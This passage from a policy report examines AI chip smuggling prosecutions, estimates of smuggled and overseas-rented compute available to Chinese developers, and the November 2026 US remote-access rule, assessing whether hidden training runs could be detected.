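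The payments in this case look stranger than the paperwork. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods and have little use for so many AI servers. A bank or supplier that saw those payments had a reason to ask whose money it was.

Hao Global, a Texas company, is the clearest of the smaller cases because the company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department, which announced the pleas that December, said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China. The $160 million includes attempted exports, so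 the group may have delivered less, but even a third of that amount would have paid for well over 1,000 chips.

Janford Realtor, in Florida, was a much smaller operation. The Justice Department charged four people in November 2025 and alleged that the company had never taken part in a property sale. According to the indictment, the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten computers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received almost $3.9 million from China. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so the 400 A100s could have completed less than half of a training run of 10^24 operations in 100 days.

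In another case, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and planned to ship them to China through Thailand.

| Case | Hardware | Shipments | Charges or plea | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | At least $510 million of servers diverted, out of $2.5 billion sold to Company-1 | 2024–25, including April–May 2025 | March 2026; Shao in December 2026 | One guilty plea, one denial, two fugitives |
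| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | 2023–24 | September 2026 | Owner arrested |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | October 2024–May 2025 | October 2025 | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Janford | 400 A100s exported; two later shipments stopped | October 2024–January 2025 for the A100s | November 2025 | Four people charged |

### The people and records behind a false name

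In each of these schemes, the paperwork misled a manufacturer or the authorities about who would receive the hardware, but several people allegedly knew it was false, which is a lot for a secret of this size. Company-1's executives knew that they were not the end users, the brokers knew the Chinese customers, and somebody told the freight company where to take the boxes.

The people involved also left records. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors have footage of the replicas being prepared and chat messages, even though the defendants allegedly used encrypted apps. In the Earthmade, Hao Global and Janford cases, they have evidence of bank transfers. A false end-user statement is easy to write, but the buyer still needs tens of millions of dollars, and money from a third party is difficult to reconcile with a claim that the named customer wants the servers for itself.

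Each company involved may have seen too little to understand what was happening. A manufacturer has the order and the end-user statement, a bank has the payment, and a freight company has the delivery address. Investigators can compel all of them to hand over their records, and can then compare those records. Before a sale, a manufacturer can only ask its customer for the same information and decide whether to believe it. This is one reason a scheme that passed a compliance review can look obvious in an indictment.

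The published accounts explain what happened in these schemes much better than how the authorities first noticed them. Commerce attributes the Megaspeed investigation to its "proactive monitoring" of possible diversion but does not say what that monitoring found. The Supermicro release describes the evidence but not the original lead. The accounts therefore don't show how often routine checks by sellers prompt an investigation, which anyone designing such checks would want to know.

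### How long the authorities took

The first charges in the Supermicro case came ten months after the $510 million of shipments in spring 2025. The scheme had begun around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges, according to the indictment as reported by China Economic Review. Shao was indicted 19 months after the spring shipments. Earthmade received the last payment from Malaysia in October 2024, and a grand jury indicted its owner 23 months later. The Hao Global case moved faster, with a guilty plea five months after the last exports. In the Janford case, the charges came about ten months after the last A100 shipments.

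The authorities were unaware for less time than these gaps suggest. Prosecutors need time to collect evidence, and they often keep investigations quiet so that suspects don't flee or destroy evidence. Commerce had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and the attorney general said that the investigation behind the December indictment had lasted more than a year. But early suspicion did not necessarily stop the trade. Company-1's servers were allegedly still leaving for China in May 2025, the same month that Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records.

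A secret developer would care most about how long it could use the chips. Even the five-month gap in the Hao Global case would leave time for a 100-day run, if the cluster was ready soon after delivery. Charges also don't stop delivered servers from running. US agents can seize a shipment before it leaves, as they did with Janford's later orders, but they can't remove servers from a data centre in China.

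Whom a buyer must hide from, and for how long, also depends on where the buyer is. The customers in these cases were allegedly companies in China, some with military ties. Chinese authorities do not enforce US export controls, so the companies mainly had to hide from US suppliers and officials until the goods arrived. Middlemen within reach of US courts took the greatest legal risk. Agents arrested Liaw, Sun and Lui in the United States. Shao is probably in China, according to Inquisitr's summary of an Associated Press report. A criminal gang that wanted to train its own model in a country whose police would act against it would have to keep hiding after delivery.

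### From diverted servers to a training run

The US government counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations between the start of the Trump administration and mid-November 2026. All of them were caught, perhaps because they were careless, unusually ambitious or unlucky. Their cases can't show what share of smugglers succeed or how many chips have reached China in total. Researchers try to estimate that total by other means.

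The court records also don't show that anyone used the chips to train a model. A data centre operator needs network equipment, power and engineers to turn servers into a cluster, and buyers who each receive a few hundred chips can't run one large job unless they pool them. The servers could equally well run finished models for customers. Bloomberg's investigation, published by Free Malaysia Today, comes closer than the court cases to showing how chips were used. It found that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale to China, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, but it did not establish that anyone trained a large model there. Prosecutors have little need to investigate how the servers are used, because exporting them without a licence is an offence whatever the buyer does with them.

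## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers infer the total from known cases and from what dealers in China offer for sale. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, but roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

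Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale inside China. A smuggled chip normally leaves a legitimate supply chain and is then sold in China, so the two totals should roughly agree. Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals.

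### Adding up the known diversions

The diversion estimate begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations, and excludes failed attempts. The twelve entries add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e) make up almost 90% of the H100e total.

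The evidence is weaker for Megaspeed than for Supermicro. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The missing chips, about 50,000, may be in China, a warehouse or a third country, so Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China. For Supermicro, it uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers, because prosecutors say that most of the servers went to China but put a value on only $510 million of them. Epoch AI also cuts the total by about a fifth to allow for false or exaggerated reports.

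The last step is to scale the result up for schemes that nobody has discovered. The following calculation is only an illustration, much simpler than the real model. Take three quarters of the Supermicro entry, half of the Megaspeed entry and all of the others, then remove a fifth for bad reports. About 150,000 H100e remain. Dividing by the share of smuggling that comes to light gives the total:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
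|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The actual diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing a single number, which nobody has measured, produces nearly the same range in the table.

Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of 10 to 80%, with a median of 25%, though one of its footnotes gives the top of the range as 60%. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud, and because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. The analogy is plausible, but tax authorities receive returns from most of the people they police and can audit a random sample to estimate how much evasion they miss, whereas no one audits a random sample of chip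 exports.

Using one rate for every scheme is also a problem. If large schemes are much easier to discover than small ones, the undiscovered ones are mostly small, and multiplying the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures by four gives too high a total. But prosecutors take a long time to bring charges, so the authorities probably knew in April 2026 of schemes that the public didn't. The Earthmade case, which they announced only in October, is a likely example and isn't in Epoch AI's table. If the allegations are true, and none of the table's anonymous brokers was part of the same scheme, its $300 million of servers would add around 8,600 chips, raising the known total by only about 3%.

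### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate is the number of sellers multiplied by the number of chips each one handles. The number of sellers comes from news reports. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

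For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers of smuggled chips, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the rough total to 146,000.

For 2025 the range widens to 20 to 200 sellers, because fewer reporters counted them. The model also allows for larger volumes between April and July, when the US was blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one seller accounted for almost $400 million. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval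 of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

These inputs come largely from what dealers told reporters, and dealers have a reason to exaggerate when looking for customers. Two dealers may also offer the same servers. Not all the chips stay in China. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

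### Combining the two

The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale median, even though the blend gives more weight to the diversion estimate, which has better evidence for individual cases. This happens because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions. Both have a long tail of very large totals, so one large draw can pull up the average.

Averaging also narrows the interval, and its lower end, 290,000, is above the lower end of either estimate. The narrowing would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but they are only partly independent because five cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total is above 300,000, which is too confident on the diversion evidence alone. If that distribution has the usual skewed (lognormal) shape, its median and lower bound imply a chance of about one in five that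 the total is below 300,000.

### Earlier estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model covers shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud providers that act as fronts by buying in bulk and sending on some of the chips. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

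Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extends the count to the end of 2025. Zakaria takes the CNAS median for 2024, treats each chip as one H100, and adds a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation. The indictment that made the Supermicro charges public raised the simulation's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000.

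| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

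The five estimates in the table are not all independent. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI takes its range of sellers for 2024 and most of its volumes per seller from CNAS. Any error in the CNAS assumptions about sellers therefore carries through to the later estimates. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth around 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share.

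### The gap in customs records

Customs data provide evidence independent of indictments and dealers' claims. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

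Smuggling would produce this pattern. Someone sending restricted servers out of Malaysia has a reason to misdescribe them, but the importer has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs about goods it can lawfully sell in China. Malaysian officials have caught misdescribed shipments. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 servers, listed in their papers as computer parts, that customs officers found in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. Four months later Malaysia stopped another shipment, which the sender had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

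The gap may also have innocent explanations. Customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory assembles a server and ships it to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records no export to China. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor, Malaysia, since 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there, which began shipping in late 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of these companies' servers may contain no restricted chips, and Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025. Malaysia's export figures may also leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone. Freight costs and shipping delays create gaps as well, but are very unlikely to explain a sixfold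 one. It would help to know whether the same gap appears for other Malaysian electronics that nobody has a reason to smuggle.

Malaysia received enough chips to supply the missing trade. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $4.9 billion of AI and graphics chips in 2024 and another $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. But companies were building large data centres in Malaysia, so most of these chips could have stayed there.

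If the whole $3.2 billion gap consists of smuggled AI servers, it represents between 90,000 and 115,000 H100e, about a sixth of Epoch AI's median. This assumes a price of $280,000 for a server with eight H100s, or twice that for one with eight Blackwells. Because Malaysia is only one route, the customs gap is consistent with a total of 660,000 H100e, but it is equally consistent with 300,000. The gap also can't simply be added to the known diversions, because some of the same servers may be in both.

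Very little of this trade appears in individual shipping records. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the customs gap.

### What smuggled chips cost

China has no law against reselling these chips, and dealers advertise them. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), which draws on interviews with middlemen and users across Asia, says that what the US government regards as a black market is "just a market" in China. Prices are therefore fairly easy to find, and they give a rough idea of what illicit supply costs.

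In 2024, an appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each through a broker in Malaysia for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, according to Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*. Epoch AI estimated that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

The premium has since grown. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, reports that servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, started at 4 million yuan (just under $600,000) around the end of 2025 and had more than doubled in price by June. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported the same month that even servers with the old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. By late November, dealers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times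 the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

Higher prices suggest that enforcement has made the chips harder to get, but growing demand would also raise prices. Licensed imports have not relieved the shortage. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the US licensed that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in by the end of 2025. The records mark them as approved but not shipped. Supply on the resale market may also have changed since the November rule on remote access. Stan reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, and that one trader credited it with a surge in sales.

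A developer would need about 1,160 B300s, or 145 servers, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, if each B300 is worth 2.5 H100s. At the highest asking price, the servers would cost about $490 million, compared with $80–100 million at US prices and $19–25 million to rent the equivalent H100s for the run. A government or a large technology company could pay that, but few criminal groups could. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $49 billion at the same price, although nobody could buy the 14,500 servers it requires on this market without driving the price up further.

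### Many small holdings

A single cluster of all 660,000 H100e could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days, but the evidence suggests that most of the chips are much more scattered. An order of 200 or 300 chips, which one dealer described as usual, is about enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The appliance company's 2,400 H100s would need four months for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Some known holdings are even smaller. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in half a year. Liu reported in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s on the network of state-owned China Telecom.

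Nvidia responded to that discovery by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's total, at 3%, but for secret training, the number that one developer can gather matters more.

Anyone who pooled smuggled chips into a cluster would have to maintain it. ChinaTalk questions how usable these chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia wouldn't service them. Independent engineers may be able to do some of this work, since GamersNexus found Chinese repair shops that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. But keeping 29,000 chips running together for a 10^26 FLOP training run is much harder than fixing single boards.

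Still, a developer would need only a fraction of the total. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimates that all AI training in China requires a dedicated pool of about 128,000 H100e, a fifth of Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips. He starts from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed, adds half because he suspects underreporting, and guesses how many training runs other Chinese developers do, so the figure is rough. He also thinks training requires China's best chips, including smuggled Blackwells, while less powerful chips are enough for inference. If he is right, developers have a strong reason to gather the smuggled Blackwells into clusters.

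The 90% interval for the number of smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide, more than four times what a 10^27 FLOP training run needs for 100 days. Under a future treaty on training runs, foreign inspectors therefore couldn't rule out a hidden frontier cluster just by comparing sales records with the chips they had found.

Researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in some models released by Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The traces suggest that the developers used Blackwells, but the chips could have been in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

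## Investigations of chips rented abroad through intermediaries

A Chinese developer can rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre abroad instead of smuggling them, and until November 2026 it generally needed no US licence to do so. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, called such rentals "perfectly legal", even when the data centre was in the United States. Investigations of these deals therefore show access through intermediaries rather than a black market. They are relevant to secret training because the same arrangements can keep a user's name from being linked to the chips it uses.

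US law long treated renting chips and buying them differently. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates the difference to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. But sales to Chinese companies' foreign units have required a licence since November 2023, a rule BIS restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore rent chips without a licence even when a seller would have needed one to sell it the same chips.

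### The companies between a chip and its user

In the simplest rental, a cloud provider owns the chips and runs the building, and its tenant signs the lease in its own name and uses the capacity. These four roles can also be split among four companies. At a colocation site, the landlord supplies space, power and cooling for servers that another company owns. A reseller may lease a block of those servers and rent them to its own clients.

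Chinese companies do several of these jobs openly. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Chai's *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (2026) reports that data centres in Malaysia alone have attracted more than $34 billion from US and Chinese investors, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. Even if outsiders know who runs a data centre, they can't tell from that who owns the chips inside or who is using them.

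The export papers, the first set of records, often omit the final user's name. They identify the company that receives the servers, and before November 2026 the exporter had no general duty to ask who would rent the servers. The lease may not name the final user either. If a reseller signs it, the site bills the reseller and may never learn who the reseller's clients are. If the user signs through a subsidiary, the provider has to trace the subsidiary's ownership to find the parent.

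Even when chips are rented through intermediaries, at least one company in the chain knows who the user is, because it collects the user's payments. Investigators could compel that company to hand over its records, but journalists have to find someone willing to talk.

### Tencent and the Japanese provider

The best-documented arrangement involves Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was renting Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips from Datasection. Datasection owns the chips and operates the site near Osaka that houses them, according to Benzinga (2025). DIGITIMES reported that the company bought 5,000 B200s in 625 servers from the manufacturer Giga Computing.

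The Financial Times reported that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 chips, in a passage quoted in Wccftech's *Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Accounts of the deal, including Tan's, often omit that qualification and say Tencent got all 15,000 chips for $1.2 billion.

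| Role | Company | What it would normally know |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the servers | Giga Computing, for 5,000 of the chips | Who bought them |
| Owns the chips and runs the site | Datasection | Who signed the contract, and how much the chips are used |
| Stands between owner and user | A third party | Who its own client is |
| Uses the capacity | Tencent, according to unnamed sources | What the chips are computing |

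Datasection has not publicly named the customer for its chips in Osaka and Sydney. It said only that they were for "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which summarises a report in Barron's. A person who learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan told Barron's that the customer was Tencent. When asked about this, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's article of the same title. The reply suggests that Datasection knew who its customer was and kept the name confidential, as suppliers commonly do.

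Tencent seems to be paying an ordinary commercial price. If the contracts last three years and cover all 15,000 chips, it pays about $3 per chip-hour, or $1.20 per H100-equivalent hour, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. If they cover only half the chips for the same period, it pays about $2.40 per H100-equivalent hour, close to the $2.35 that customers were paying for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026. Smuggled Blackwell servers, by contrast, sell for several times the US price.

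Together, the 15,000 chips also provide a large amount of compute, equivalent to about 37,500 H100e. A single cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 77 days, but some of these chips are in Osaka and others are in Sydney, thousands of kilometres away. A batch of 5,000 in one building could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

### Other Chinese tenants

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, is a smaller tenant. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that it was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan, who relays the report, considers that enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" too little to train new ones. This is about right for the largest models, since the chips amount to around 5,750 H100e and would need almost 14 years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. However,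 they could do a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in 17 days, and in 50 days they could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, which is large enough to fall under the EU's rules.

The largest known tenant is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. SemiAnalysis describes it as the biggest customer of Oracle, the US cloud company. Their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may eventually reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s, or about 625,000 H100e. A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in under seven weeks. It would be very hard to hide, and ByteDance and Oracle have not tried to hide their business relationship.

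According to Tan, ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer the region to the United States because US agencies have more power to collect intelligence on US soil. US law lets those agencies obtain information about foreigners from US cloud providers. If Tan is right about the motive, some of these companies care about secrecy, but they probably want to protect their research, since they have published the resulting models.

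Tan reports that at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have also sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. This shows demand among institutions that US officials especially want to keep away from these chips. Tan's count doesn't show how many of the eleven succeeded or how much compute they wanted, and a request for a few chips would count the same as a request for thousands.

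### How much capacity Chinese companies could rent

Cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. In a May newsletter article, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates a lower limit of about 670,000 H100 equivalents and an upper limit of about 9 million.

The upper limit is King's estimate of the capacity available for commercial rent worldwide. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that US frontier developers use, including data centres that opened as late as May 2026, leaves about 11 million. A final adjustment for Nvidia's smaller customers, which the sales data group together as "Other", lowers the total to 9 million.

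Other customers already occupy most of the capacity counted as available to rent, as the shortage of early 2026 showed. The big cloud companies also need chips for their own products, and Epoch AI, whose ownership data King uses, cautions that they rent out only part of what they have. Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million H100e to Google's own chip designs. Any of these chips that run Google's search engine or advertising are not for rent, so the limit is too high if King did not subtract them.

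The deduction for frontier developers is also uncertain, because nobody outside those companies has a list of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's share by converting the electrical capacity that OpenAI added in a given year into chips, assuming that OpenAI received the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's customers in general. If OpenAI got more than its share of the newest chips, which do more work per watt, the method underestimates its compute and overestimates what is left for everyone else.

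King's lower limit adds up the rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the real number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. A simulation by ChinaTalk gave a similar result, about 1 million. Both figures are of the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, so Chinese companies may have obtained as much compute by renting as others did by smuggling. But a sum of press reports leaves out deals that no reporter found, and it may include capacity that is reserved but not yet running. It also goes out of date quickly, since the planned ByteDance cluster alone would come close to 670,000.

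King writes that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. If that share is 670,000 H100e, the percentage implies that China has about 1.1 million H100e of its own, close to Epoch AI's count of the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips to that count would reduce the increase to about 40%. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute is much higher still, at around 2.8 million H100e, about four times the 670,000.

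The lower limit is the more useful of King's numbers for assessing covert training. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2,900 H100e, which is 0.4% of the compute that Chinese companies are already known to rent and 0.03% of the 9 million H100e. Comparing totals could never reveal a run this small.

### The November rule and foreign-owned data centres

The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 affects nearly everyone in these arrangements in two ways, one based on where the chips go and the other on who uses them.

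The location-based licence requirement covers chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting other officials. The requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips. For example, a Malaysian company that rents only to Malaysian hospitals needs a licence for its next delivery of chips, while a US company in Malaysia does not, provided that monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

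The part based on use applies worldwide, including to US companies. Its threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 Blackwells, and INF Tech reportedly rented more than seven times that amount. The table shows when an exporter needs a licence for new chips. It leaves out owners with a Chinese parent, for whom a licence is always required.

| Owner and place | With Chinese tenants above the threshold | Without them |
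|---|---|---|
| US company in one of the five countries | Licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Other foreign company in one of the five countries | Licence | Licence |
| Japanese company in Japan or Australia | Licence | No licence |

If the reports about Tencent are correct, Datasection must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving that customer, or "face future export restrictions". The rule counts indirect access, so using an intermediary makes no difference. Datasection also plans a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Any chips for that cluster that had not arrived by November now need a licence, regardless of who rents them.

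The duty also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese tenant, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster. This matters for detection because the company that runs the site has usage records that a distant chip exporter lacks. BIS had been more lenient a few months earlier, when it issued its May guidance and told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

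BIS can still grant licences under the rule. It will review applications case by case under the rule's use-based part, but it is not yet clear how many it will approve. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so details such as the threshold could change.

Foreign data-centre owners will bear most of the cost. The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that the exemption could give US cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. Tan warned in May that the expense of vetting tenants might lead foreign-owned data centres to buy Chinese chips instead, over which US rules on tenants would have much less force. That is more of a long-term risk, since Tan also reports that Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to spare for export. If the exemption moves business to US-owned sites, companies that US authorities can easily question will hold more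 of the region's capacity.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres inside the United States, although there they would be within reach of US court orders. The new control covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Before the rule, Tan argued that closing only the foreign route would encourage this move. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House, would let BIS regulate such rentals too.

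### What filings and reporters can find

Almost everything known about these rentals comes from company announcements and from people who spoke to journalists. The announcements give details about hardware and money. Datasection's forecasts, for example, list its projects by city. They include 5,000 B300s in Inzai, near Tokyo, and 34.2 billion yen of revenue from its first Australian project in the financial year to March 2027. The company also disclosed that late deliveries had delayed the Sydney site. It publishes this information so that its shareholders can judge its prospects, but a privately owned operator could withhold most of it.

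The public learned the tenant's name from unnamed sources. The Financial Times and Barron's both identified Tencent, which makes the claim more credible, though the two reports may rest on the same few people. The identification also came after the contracts were signed. A delay of a few months hardly matters when a tenant stays for years, and Tan reports that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. But a tenant that rented 5,000 Blackwells for a single training run of 10^25 FLOP could have left before any report was published.

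Small tenants are unlikely to appear in the documented cases. Renting enough H100s for a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $2 million. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is about 1% of what Datasection expects from its first Australian project in one year, and no company announces a customer of that size to its investors. Reporters also have little reason to look for such a tenant unless something else makes it interesting, such as a link to the military. The documented cases therefore nearly all involve large companies that are well known or have unusually large contracts. The absence of criminal groups from these cases is weak evidence that none has rented chips for training.

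Neither kind of source reveals much about what the chips computed. A contract specifies how many chips are rented and for how long, and those terms could fit inference as well as training. When the press reports a purpose, as with INF Tech, the information comes from the user or people close to it. The provider may know no more than they disclose, because cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, though Tan adds that they have the technical ability to do so.

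## Incident reports on stolen cloud accounts and hidden cryptocurrency mines

Unlike Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, criminals have obtained computing power without paying for it, often to mine cryptocurrency. A mining computer makes an enormous number of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first receives new coins. Thieves can therefore make money from other people's computers without finding a buyer. Reports of illicit mining give some idea of how much computing power criminals have taken or hidden.

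### The Parks case

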